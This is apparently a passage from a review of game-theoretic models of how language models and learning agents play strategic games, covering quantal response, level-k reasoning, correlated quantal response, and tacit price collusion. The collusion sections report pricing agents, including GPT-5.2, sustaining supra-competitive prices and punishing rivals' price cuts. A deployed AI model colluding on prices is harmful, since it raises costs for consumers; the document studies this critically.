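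Most people would expect the 9 to attract Row, and in a quantal response equilibrium it does. Suppose that p were 1/2 or less. Left would then be at least as good as Right for Column, so q would be at least 1/2. Up would pay Row at least 4.5 and Down at most 0.5, so Row would play Up more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption. So p is above 1/2 for every positive λ. It follows that Column plays Left less than half the time. And because Row plays Up more often than Down, Up must pay more, which puts q above 1/10. Solving the two formulas together gives the exact values:

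| λ | Row plays Up | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 89% | 31% |
| 5 | 70% | 12% |
| 10 | 61% | 10% |
| Nash equilibrium | 50% | 10% |

For any fixed λ above zero, raising the payoff of 9 makes Row play Up more often, whereas Nash equilibrium predicts no change. An experimenter could test this prediction without estimating λ, as long as λ stays the same when the payoff changes.

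### Limited depth

In a level-k model, k is the number of steps of reasoning a player takes. A level-0 player does not reason about the others and might choose at random. A level-1 player makes the best response to level-0 players, a level-2 player makes the best response to level-1 players, and so on. The classic test is the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to name 0. If level-0 guesses average 50, a level-1 player names 33.3, a level-2 player 22.2 and a level-3 player 14.8. The average human guess in Rosemarie Nagel's 1995 experiment was about 37.

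In the unequal matching pennies, a level-1 Row expects Column to choose at random and plays Up. A level-2 Column answers with Right, and a level-3 Row answers that with Down. If most Rows are at level 1, Rows will play Up more than half the time, as quantal response players do, so an excess of Up doesn't show which model is correct. Quantal response players choose noisily but have correct beliefs about the others, while level-k players choose exactly but have wrong beliefs. In *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer connect the two models by letting players differ in λ and underestimate how sharply others respond.

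### How language models play

Language models differ from people in fairly consistent directions. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) reviewed fifteen studies, most of them of models now several generations old. The language models tended to divide money more equally than people, cooperate more, and guess closer to the equilibrium in beauty contests. They did worse than people at coordinating when the two players preferred different outcomes. The sizes of these differences are much less certain, and two of the fifteen studies had no human subjects. The clearest figure is that GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, compared with 37% for people.

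Teo proposes that language models reproduce the textbook solutions in their training data, while people deviate from them systematically because they can't do the full calculation. The Prisoner's Dilemma figure fits this badly, since the textbook solution is never to cooperate and GPT-3.5 was further from it than people were. Teo also lets the "textbook" baseline be a level-k or quantal response prediction where Nash equilibrium is implausible, which makes the proposal hard to refute unless the baseline is fixed in advance.

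In the later *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) looked for levels of reasoning in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Larger models made lower guesses in the beauty contest, but only after Teo excluded two of the six sizes. The reported significance level of 0.042 is 1 in 24, the chance that four models would fall in that order by chance alone. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 0.9, 44.5 or 39.2, depending on the numerical precision used. The largest model guessed 44.44 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. This number equals 100 × (2/3)², the highest guess left after twice ruling out guesses that are too high to win, and is not in the sequence that starts at 50. The number of reasoning steps it represents depends on where the counting starts.

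Teo's second game was a public goods game with four players and ten rounds. Each player receives 20 tokens a round, and every token put into a common pot pays 0.4 to each of the four players. People start by contributing about half of their tokens and then cut back by 0.91 tokens a round. Qwen models of every size slightly increased their contributions over the rounds, averaged over settings. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. Yet it kept contributing its usual amount when the prompt identified the last round, at all but one temperature. Teo concludes that the models are "static" level-k players, which choose a level of reasoning based on the type of game and keep it, without working backwards from the end or revising their beliefs.

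"Static" describes these results well, but "level-k" is doubtful. A player loses 0.6 on each token it contributes, whatever the others do, so a selfish player at level 1 or above would contribute nothing. Level-k reasoning can't explain the contributions unless we add a preference for cooperation. The finding also may not extend to stronger models. Teo mentions a benchmark of 25 models in which capable ones stop cooperating in the last round.

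A result about how guesses vary is probably more useful for predicting groups. Human guesses in the beauty contest cluster at several levels. Raising a Qwen model's temperature only spread its guesses around a single level, much as a lower λ would. Mixing models with different settings raised the relative spread of guesses from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200.

### Between observation and action

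*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks inside three open-weight models to find where their errors arise. In one experiment, a model repeatedly played a two-action game against an opponent that chose action A with a fixed, unknown probability. The researchers trained probes, simple linear formulas that estimate this probability from the model's internal activations. The probes' estimates were more accurate than those the models gave when asked.

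The models made little use of this information. An agent that played the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. Llama 3.1 70B covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play. When the researchers shifted a model's activations towards a different belief about the opponent, its choices changed in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. The models also favoured particular action letters.

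A probe can find information that the model never uses, so calling the probe's estimate the model's "belief" is debatable. In this experiment, a formula that used only the past moves listed in the prompt did almost as well as the probe. The 95% result can therefore be read as showing that the models would have earned more by counting the opponent's past moves and choosing the best reply.

The models' beliefs were also inaccurate. The probes became less accurate when identifying the opponent took several steps of reasoning, and by round 10 the models' updates followed Bayes' rule less than half as closely as at the start. The models therefore made errors both in their beliefs, which quantal response equilibrium assumes are correct, and in their choices, which level-k assumes are exact. A λ fitted to such play would combine both kinds of error with a bias toward certain letters, and there is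 little reason to expect it to stay constant across games.

### Correlated quantal response

The logit model also assumes that agents randomise independently. Correlated equilibrium drops that assumption, but it requires agents to follow every recommendation that benefits them, and it usually allows many outcomes. *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) combines the two models into one, CQRE, which lets agents disobey some recommendations and still predicts a single joint distribution.

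They first relax the obedience constraints. Let ρ(a, a₋ᵢ) be the probability that agent i plays a while the others play a₋ᵢ. For every agent i, every action a and every alternative a′, CQRE requires

Σ ρ(a, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(a′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ γ(i, a)

where the sum runs over the others' actions. The left side is what agent i would gain by playing a′ whenever the mediator recommends a, weighted by how often that happens. In a correlated equilibrium the right side is zero. Here it is a slack γ(i, a) of zero or more, and each action of each agent has its own.

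Many distributions may satisfy these constraints, so CQRE selects the most evenly spread one, which has the highest entropy, −Σ ρ log ρ. Exactly one such distribution always exists, because Nash equilibria satisfy the constraints and entropy has a single maximum on a convex set. This distribution is the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium when there is no slack, and it makes all outcomes equally likely when there is enough.

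In the unequal matching pennies, suppose that each of the four outcomes has probability 1/4. When the mediator recommends Down, Row could switch to Up and gain 9 × 1/4 − 1 × 1/4 = 2. No other switch brings a gain, so a slack of 2 on Down permits this distribution. If the slack on Down is 1 and the others are 0, the maximum-entropy solution gives 15% to each outcome with Left and 35% to each outcome with Right. Row still plays Up half the time. Row's excess of Up appears only when Column has some slack as well. Adding 0.1 for Column's Left gives

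| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 24.5% | 30.5% |
| **Down** | 14.5% | 30.5% |

Row now plays Up 55% of the time and Column plays Left 39% of the time. Up and Left occur together 24.5% of the time, rather than the 21.5% expected if the players chose independently, and no logit model can represent this difference.

The theory doesn't determine how large the slacks should be, so Zhao and colleagues chose them to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies and the prediction, a measure that is zero when the two match exactly. They compared the result with a logit model that had one fitted λ. Their main data come from twelve two-by-two games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had used with human subjects. Six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, made 201,600 one-shot decisions in these games. Further experiments used games with more actions or a third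 player.

| Players | Separate fits | CQRE divergence | Logit divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 12 games | 12 | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| Two AI models, same 12 games | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| A person and an AI model, same 12 games | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |
| Two AI models, 7 larger games | 147 | 1.09 | 3.43 |
| Three AI models, 1 game | 56 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

CQRE has the lower divergence in every case except pairs of a person and an AI model. The people and models in those pairs did not play each other. Zhao and colleagues constructed the data by multiplying human frequencies by AI frequencies, which makes the choices independent, as the logit model assumes.

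When AI models play the twelve games, CQRE's average advantage over the logit model is small and depends on one game. CQRE is clearly better in five games and clearly worse in five. Without the seventh game, where CQRE does much better, the logit model would be slightly ahead on average. Both CQRE and the logit model describe AI players far worse than human players, with divergences about 59 times as large for CQRE and 26 times as large for the logit model. The AI models answered each question separately and shared no signal, so they had no way to coordinate, and CQRE's ability to represent coordination probably contributed little.

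In the seven larger games, CQRE was better in 111 of 147 pairings and the logit model in 24. But the logit model's average divergences in two of these games, 10.6 and 7.4, are too high to be best fits. With λ = 0 the logit model makes all outcomes equally likely, which limits the divergence to at most ln 9 ≈ 2.2 in a game with nine outcomes and ln 25 ≈ 3.2 in one with 25. The fitting procedure must have missed better values of λ, so the comparisons in these two games, including 36 of CQRE's wins, are unreliable. In the other five games, the average divergence is 1.14 for CQRE and 1.20 for the logit model.

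CQRE predicts especially poorly when play is concentrated. In one three-action game, pairs of GPT-5 models chose the Nash equilibrium 98% to 99% of the time. A logit model with a high λ can match that, but maximum entropy keeps some probability on other outcomes. CQRE still did better for GPT-5 pairs in several other games. This weakness will matter more if newer models play more predictably.

### Fit and prediction

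All of these comparisons measure how well a model describes the data it was fitted to. A two-by-two game has four outcome frequencies, only three of which can vary independently because they add up to 1, and CQRE has four slacks to match them. It can't match every distribution, because some don't maximise entropy for any choice of slacks, but it has much more freedom than a logit model with one λ.

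A fairer comparison uses the version of CQRE in which all actions share one slack. On the human data, its average divergence is 0.0072, against 0.0093 for the logit model and 0.0040 for full CQRE. So about 40% of full CQRE's improvement over the logit model requires no additional parameters. But the one-slack version fits better than the logit model in six games, worse in five and equally well in one. Zhao and colleagues did not test any version on games or models left out of the fitting. They found that the slacks fitted to different pairs of models vary in far fewer ways than their number would allow, so a simpler version might predict nearly as well.

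Researchers have long faced the same problem with human subjects. Quantal response equilibrium assumes that each agent sees its payoffs with random errors, and the logit formula follows from one particular distribution of those errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the researcher may choose the distribution, the theory can reproduce any behaviour in any single game, as long as every action has some probability. This holds even if the errors must average zero and have the same distribution for every action.

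For example, suppose that Up is worth 3 more to Row than Down, but Row plays Up only 10% of the time. Suppose also that the error on Up is equally likely to fall anywhere between −20 and 20. The error on Down is 4 higher than the error on Up, except when the error on Up is above 16, which happens 10% of the time. In those cases, the error on Down is 36 lower. Both errors then have the same distribution, with an average of zero. Yet Down looks better than Up 90% of the time, because the extra 4 in its error more than makes up for its payoff being 3 lower.

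Each additional freedom makes a good fit less impressive. In the unequal matching pennies, the options are:

| Model | What the analyst can adjust | Behaviour it can match |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nothing | Up 50%, Left 10% |
| Logit, one λ | One number | A single curve of combinations |
| Logit, one λ per player | Two numbers | Any with Up above 50% and Left between 10% and 50% |
| Unrestricted quantal response | The distribution of errors | Any without a probability of 0 or 1 |

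If Row plays Up 80% of the time and Column plays Left 20% of the time, no single λ fits both players, but 1.39 for Row and 2.31 for Column fit exactly. Haile and colleagues note that researchers working with human data have given each player a separate λ after a shared one failed. An analyst can also adjust the utilities. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) used Gemini Pro's play and stated reasoning to reconstruct a payoff function for it, with terms for the other agents' payoffs and for keeping actions similar.

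Haile and colleagues recommend changing the game while holding the distribution of errors fixed, because the theory then predicts which way behaviour moves. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) instead restricts the responses directly. Agents must choose better actions more often, and must choose an action more often when its expected payoff rises and the others stay the same. In the unequal matching pennies, the first condition alone rules out all but a fifth of the combinations, those in the third row of the table. *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum, 2019) develops a test that doesn't require the logit form.

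Models with a fixed distribution of errors have a mixed record of predicting how people play. Haile and colleagues cite one study in which a single distribution explained how behaviour changed with the payoffs, one in which researchers tested a fixed distribution and rejected it, and one in which it predicted poorly across different games. Most researchers estimate a new λ for each version of a game, which gives them no forecast for the next version.

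*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested predictions for language models on held-out data and corrected an earlier release of the same work. In its bluffing game, two players each draw a number from 1 to 6, claim that number or a higher one, and decide which claims to challenge. The higher claim earns 3. A player who catches a bluff earns 4, and the bluffer loses 4. But λ was fitted using utilities from a different game, in which a successful bluff earned the claimed number plus 2. The corrected paper discloses the mismatch but keeps those utilities, and treats λ as a summary of behaviour rather than a measure of rationality. The original software had also recorded empty replies as honest claims of 1, including 99.5% of the moves by one model, Kimi K2.

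The audit fitted several models of behaviour to 70% of the games and used them to predict bluffing in the rest. It measured their predictions by average log-likelihood per decision, where higher is better and a coin toss scores −0.693. For the five language models with usable data, quantal response scored between −0.693 and −0.680, while using each language model's average bluffing rate scored between −0.650 and −0.363. This is weak evidence against quantal response itself, because the audit fitted it with the wrong utilities. The exact equilibrium of the real game also predicted badly, and that result doesn't depend on λ. In that equilibrium, players always bluff with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3, but Claude Haiku bluffed 50%, 82% and 88% of the time with a 1, 2 and 3 respectively.

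The successful forecast was also narrow, covering more games of the same kind by the same language models. An average rate of bluffing doesn't take payoffs into account, so a designer can't use it to predict what would happen if catching a bluff earned 8 instead of 4. The rate may also change when only the wording does. GPT-4o-mini's rate went from 8% to about two thirds when Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the same incentives differently.

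## Can game theory say when pricing agents will keep prices high?

The theory of repeated games predicts how behaviour changes when payoffs, patience or information change. Researchers have tested these predictions most thoroughly on tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without any agreement. Competition law mainly targets agreements, so it may not cover pricing software that arrives at high prices by itself. The two benchmarks are the competitive price, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round of pricing, and the monopoly price, which is what one owner of all the sellers would charge. Some economists call high prices collusive only if a threat of punishment keeps them high, and much of the dispute below is about whether it does.

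### Patience and threats

Suppose that two sellers each earn C a round while both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns D for one round. The other seller then charges the competitive price for ever, and both earn N a round. This is the grim trigger policy in a market. With a discount factor of γ, the same comparison as in the Prisoner's Dilemma favours the high price if C/(1 − γ) is at least D + γN/(1 − γ), which rearranges to

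γ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N)

If D is 5, C is 4 and N is 2, the sellers need a γ of at least 1/3 to keep the price high. At γ = 1/2, keeping the price high is worth 8 and undercutting is worth 7. At γ = 1/4, keeping the price high is worth about 5.3 and undercutting is worth about 5.7.

Every seller has to meet this condition, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, extend the condition to sellers that may miss a price cut. If the rival notices a cut with probability ρ, undercutting leads to punishment only with that probability, and the condition becomes

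γ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + ρ(C − N))

With the same profits, the right side is 1/(1 + 2ρ). The required patience γ is 1/3 when the rival detects every cut and 1/2 when it detects half of them. If the rival never detects a cut, no γ below 1 is enough. Making one seller less patient, or hiding prices from it, should therefore weaken collusion.

Sellers that meet the condition won't necessarily collude, because the folk theorem also implies that patient sellers can sustain the competitive price and many prices in between.

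### From Q-learning to language models

The experiments that made algorithmic collusion a prominent topic used Q-learning. A Q-learner keeps a table of estimates of the long-run value of each price in each situation, such as each pair of prices from the last round. After every round, it moves the estimate for the price it charged towards the profit it earned plus γ times the highest estimate in the new situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that such learners consistently reach prices above the competitive level without communicating. When a seller cut its price, a limited period of punishment followed, and then prices gradually returned to a high level.

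Most later experiments reuse their market. Each unit costs a seller 1, and a seller's share of customers falls smoothly as its price rises. With two sellers, the competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Each seller earns 0.223 a round at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price. A seller can earn at most 0.412 in a round by undercutting a rival that charges the monopoly price. The grim trigger can therefore sustain the monopoly price if γ is at least about 0.39. Experimenters usually set γ at 0.95.

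Q-learners need a very long training period, which limits their use by real firms, but language models can set prices without one. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of collusion. Prices rose above the competitive level under both prompts tested, and rose further when the prompt repeated the importance of profit than when it pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the newer GPT-5.2 still set an average price of 1.79.

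Fish and colleagues also looked for signs of threats. They reset the market to earlier rounds and replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised its price by 0.039, about 5% of the monopoly markup, while a sentence about undercutting lowered it by a similar amount. Agents also tended to charge less after a rival did, which Fish and colleagues interpret as consistent with reward and punishment.

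One test by Fish and colleagues is weak evidence against the prediction about patience. When they told agents in the prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, prices averaged 1.685, against 1.689 without this instruction. They suggest that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the agents pay more attention to it, and the agents' plans did mention price wars more often. The evidence is weak because a seller with a γ of 0.95 also prefers earlier profit, and the theory predicts a fall in price only if patience drops below the threshold.

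### Unequal sellers

Keppo and colleagues gave their agents an explicit discount factor, 0.95 for a patient seller and 0 for a myopic one. The agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. They saw their own sales and profits and, in most conditions, their rivals' past prices. They had to learn from experience how customers responded to prices. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds. A run ended early if all prices stayed within 5% of one another for 100 rounds.

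| Two sellers | Average price | Above competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, one without its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Both myopic | 1.47 | 0% |

Both predictions about direction were correct. They also held in a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, where prices rose 57% when both sellers were patient, compared with 36% when the sellers had unequal patience and 42% when they had unequal data.

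The size of the changes fits the model less well. A seller with a γ of 0 always gains by undercutting, so the model implies that one myopic seller should bring prices down to 1.47. Prices fell only to 1.62, close to the midpoint between the all-patient and all-myopic prices, as if each agent had followed its own pricing habit.

Game theory can explain some of the remaining rise in another way. If the myopic seller always makes its best response to the patient seller's price, the patient seller earns most by charging about 1.64, and the myopic seller responds by charging about 1.55. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the two sellers charged about 1.65 and 1.60. But this explanation involves no punishment, so it is a different theory from the one under test, and it was proposed after the result was known.

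Game theory gives no exact forecast for the data experiment because nobody knows the right value of ρ. The seller without its rival's past prices could still notice some price cuts, since its own sales drop when the rival undercuts it.

GPT-5-mini's prices were further from the theory's predictions. Two patient agents charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price, so both would have earned more by charging less. Two myopic agents charged an average of 1.05, far below the competitive price and barely above cost.

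### More sellers

Adding sellers should make collusion harder, because a seller that undercuts several rivals can take customers from all of them. Keppo and colleagues found that prices first rose when the number of patient sellers went from two to three, reaching 36% above the competitive level. Prices then fell to 11% above that level with four sellers and 3% with five.

These percentages all use the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 as their base, but the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 1.33 for four sellers in the same market. The table shows the price rises recalculated from the competitive price for each number of sellers, and how patient sellers must be for the grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price.

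| Patient sellers | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Observed price | Rise above competitive price | Patience needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 46% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 23% | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 15% | 0.62 |

On this measure, four sellers kept prices as far above the competitive level as two did. With five sellers, prices never settled, so the figure used is the lowest price in the final round, which was still clearly above the competitive level.

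The required patience rises with the number of sellers, but even with five it is far below 0.95. The grim trigger could therefore have sustained the monopoly price in all four markets, and the theory doesn't explain why three sellers reached that price and four did not. The three sellers may have reached it by accident, since their price of 2.00 is a round number and exactly twice the cost.

### Different models in one market

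The patience condition has no term for an agent's ability, so it neither predicted nor ruled out the result when Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion one. Prices were 21% above the competitive level, almost the same as with two of the larger models, but took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The researchers think the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

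Game theory did allow for collusion between a language model and a Q-learner, since both had a discount factor (γ) of 0.95. But these pairs never settled, and their final prices were only 2% to 8% above the competitive level. Keppo and colleagues conclude that a mix of different algorithms can disrupt collusion.

Lee's experiment suggests that diversity in itself doesn't matter much. It used cheap versions of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek in markets of four sellers. Lee ran each of eleven combinations 20 times, with 200 rounds per run, and measured how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured. All-Claude markets captured 79%, all-Gemini markets 72% and all-DeepSeek markets 24%. All-GPT markets captured none, mostly because their prices drifted above the monopoly level. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily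 be due to chance.

The choice of models seemed to matter more. Markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers captured 73%, well above the average of the two single-model markets. But the evidence for any one pairing is weak, because none of the effects remains statistically significant after Lee's correction for testing several mixtures.

All these agents faced the same payoffs and instructions. A theory based on payoffs, patience and information can explain the differences only if the models differ in patience, which Lee did not measure. A simpler explanation is that the models opened at different prices. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which these two models almost stopped changing them. When a rival newly undercut them in this later period, Gemini agents lowered their price in the next round only 22% of the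 time, and Claude agents 18%. In the markets they shared, DeepSeek agents charged about six cents less than Gemini agents and earned more.

A grim trigger would have punished that undercutting. It also cannot explain the four all-Gemini runs in which prices froze at 3.00. Each seller in those runs earned less than half of the competitive profit, so a return to competitive pricing would have raised their profits and could not have served as a punishment.

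### High prices without threats

Prices can also stay high because of how sellers learn about their customers. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) study sellers that use a common, simple procedure. Each seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, leaving out its rivals' prices, then charges the price that would maximise profit if the line were correct.

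For example, suppose that two sellers have no costs and each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 10/3, and the monopoly price is 5. Suppose also that the two prices have always moved together. When a seller raised its price by 1, it lost two units because of its own increase and gained one because of its rival's. In its data, sales therefore equal 10 − p, and the most profitable price on that line is 5. Each seller arrives at the monopoly price because it underestimates how many customers it would lose by raising its price alone or gain by cutting its price alone. If the rival's price had risen by only k on average when a seller raised its own by 1, the sellers could settle at 10/(3 − k), which is 4 when k is 1/2.

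Baek and colleagues show that prices can start to move together even if sellers first experiment independently. If the sellers experiment with prices that are all above the competitive price or all below it, their later adjustments tend to go in the same direction. The resulting correlation biases their next estimates and keeps the adjustments aligned. With two sellers, at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average experimental prices guarantee high prices later. High prices also appeared in simulations based on Greater Boston's rental market. Cao and Hu (2026), in *LLM Collusion*, analyse how prices can also become linked when two sellers rely on the same pre-trained model and share its bias.

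The result depends on sellers ceasing to experiment. In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Wu and Zeevi (2026) have sellers keep adding random variation to their prices. If the variation stays at full strength, sellers that ignore their rivals' prices end up at the competitive price. If it fades too quickly, they can end up anywhere in a range of prices, depending on chance events in each run. Wu and Zeevi also find that sellers that include rivals' prices in their estimates earn more than those that don't. Ignoring rivals is therefore a poor strategy to choose deliberately, though some sellers may do it because they lack data on rivals' prices.

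Q-learners can also reach high prices without threats. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (Arslan, Kim and Xiao, 2026) reports an experiment in which four agents either kept the same trading partner throughout or changed partners at random. Keeping the same partner raised profits during training by 27% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, and the effect was positive in all twenty paired runs. Repeated-game theory predicts an effect in this direction, because a seller can punish a rival only if they meet again.

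But in half of the conditions, the part of the agent that set prices could not see the rival's prices, so it couldn't respond to a price cut. Keeping the same partner raised final prices just as much in those conditions, and the effect lasted to the end of training. When agents could see each other's prices, the effect shrank as training continued. Arslan and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it needs repeating.

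They suspect a process called spontaneous coupling. When both sellers happen to try high prices at the same time, both earn well, and each raises its estimate of how profitable its price is. Two sellers that always face each other share these rounds, so their prices drift upwards together. About half of the predictions that Arslan and colleagues derived from this explanation were right about the direction of the effect, so the explanation remains plausible but unproven.

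### How to tell the two apart

High prices alone can't show which explanation is correct. The most direct test is to force one seller to cut its price and see what its rival does. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copy a running market, force a cut in the copy, and use the same random numbers in both. Any later difference between the two is due to the cut, apart from some noise in the models' computation.

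When one seller in this market cuts its price, a rival that cares only about the current round also lowers its own, by 0.29 to 0.44 for each unit of the cut. Punishment is larger than this ordinary response and makes the cut unprofitable. Arslan and colleagues estimate that the ordinary response explains a third to a half of what looks like punishment in their experiment, counting only cases where the rival could see the cut.

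By this standard, Tran and Yu confirm that Q-learners in the pricing market punish. The Q-learners responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices 1.3 times as much, and the forced cut lost money. Arslan and colleagues' own test for punishment was inconclusive. It used a coarser table than Calvano and colleagues did, and its exploration faded faster.

Language models rarely punish rivals for cutting prices. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 did, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the cut almost exactly, well beyond the ordinary response. gpt-oss-20b showed the same link between its price and its rival's last price that Fish and colleagues had read as a sign of punishment. But it did so even when told to care only about the current round, so the link is weak evidence of a threat.

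Tran and Yu also trained small language models that reached the same prices for different reasons. They trained some copies of Qwen3-0.6B against a rival that always matched the model's last price, and others against a rival that often undercut it. When paired with a copy of itself, each kind of model charged about twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. In pairs trained against the matching rival, neither seller reacted to a 10% price cut, so the cut was profitable. In pairs trained against the undercutting rival, the other seller matched the cut in full, and cutting lost money in four of nine training runs. A study of only prices and profits could not have distinguished the two kinds of pair, because the prices hardly ever moved.

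Other changes to the market help as well:

| Change | If threats keep prices high | If learning or habit does |
|---|---|---|
| Force one seller to cut its price | The rival cuts by more than the ordinary response, and the cut loses money | The rival makes at most the ordinary response, and the cut pays |
| Remove all information about rivals' cuts | Prices fall | Prices can stay high |
| Make sellers care only about the current round | Prices fall to the competitive level | Prices can stay high |
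| Multiply all amounts of money by ten | Prices rise tenfold | Prices may rise by some other factor |

The last test detects rules that depend on particular numbers. Tran and Yu ran it on seven prompted pricing agents and found that six changed where they set prices relative to the competitive and monopoly levels, a change that no equilibrium predicts.

Prices could fall when sellers become myopic simply because a language model associates "immediate profit" with low prices, so the fall does not prove that a threat of punishment had kept prices high. Keppo and colleagues did not force any agent to cut its price, and they say that their experiments do not identify why the agents collude. Their results therefore support the theory's predictions about the direction of price changes, but not its explanation that punishment sustains high prices.

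### What the theory predicts

Game theory gives a set of possible prices rather than an exact prediction. For patient sellers, the set runs from the competitive price to the monopoly price, and some groups of language models settle outside that range. The theory also does not give the probability of each price. In Lee's all-DeepSeek markets, ten runs ended near the competitive level and five near the monopoly level, and the payoffs do not indicate those proportions.

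Game theory is better at predicting whether a change in the game will raise or lower prices. Less patience and less data lowered prices in both models that Keppo and colleagues tested, and keeping the same partner raised prices among Q-learners. Adding a third seller is a clear exception. These forecasts also require keeping the model the same and the wording similar, because changing either can affect prices more than changing the game does.

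A forecast can be right about whether prices will rise but wrong about why, and so mislead someone who acts on the explanation. For example, a regulator who believed that lasting partnerships raise prices only by making punishment possible might hide sellers' prices from one another. Among Arslan and colleagues' Q-learners, keeping the same partner would have raised prices just as much even with prices hidden.

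## Which strategies spread when users and markets select among agents?

In evolutionary game theory, each agent follows a fixed policy, usually called a strategy, and strategies that earn more become more common because others copy them. The theory doesn't assume that agents reason or learn. Biologists developed it for animals, where a high payoff means more offspring. With AI agents, a high payoff might mean more users, since people can switch to whichever assistant seems to do best for its owner.

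### Growth by imitation

Suppose that a share xᵢ of a very large population uses strategy i, which earns uᵢ on average against randomly chosen opponents. Let ū be the average payoff of the whole population. The replicator equation is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

so a strategy spreads while it earns more than the average and shrinks while it earns less. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) describes how imitation can produce this equation. From time to time, a user picks another user at random and, if the other earned more, switches to their strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. The net flow of users from strategy j to strategy i is then xᵢxⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ), and adding up these flows over every j gives the right side of the equation.

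A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no other strategy can spread from a small start. Write u(s, t) for what strategy s earns against strategy t. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every other strategy t, either

u(s, s) > u(t, s), or u(s, s) = u(t, s) and u(s, t) > u(t, t)

The first condition concerns games against s, which are nearly all games when almost everyone plays s. The second matters only when another strategy does as well against s as s itself does. If everyone uses an evolutionarily stable strategy, the population is at a Nash equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria fail the second condition and so are not evolutionarily stable.

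### Tit-for-tat among defectors

Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose some agents play tit-for-tat, the rest always defect, and each pair plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects).

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
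|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat earns** | 30 | 9 |
| **A defector earns** | 14 | 10 |

In a mixed pair, the defector gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while tit-for-tat gets 0 and then 1 nine times. If a share x of the population plays tit-for-tat, those agents average 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x, and defectors average 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x. Tit-for-tat earns more when 17x is greater than 1, and the replicator equation becomes

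dx/dt = x(1 − x)(17x − 1)

Tit-for-tat therefore dies out if it starts below 1/17 of the population, about 6%, and takes over if it starts above that. This happens because each strategy is evolutionarily stable against the other. With T rounds the threshold is 1/(2T − 3), so cooperation can spread from a smaller initial share when agents interact for longer. At 100 rounds, the threshold falls to 1/197, about 0.5%.

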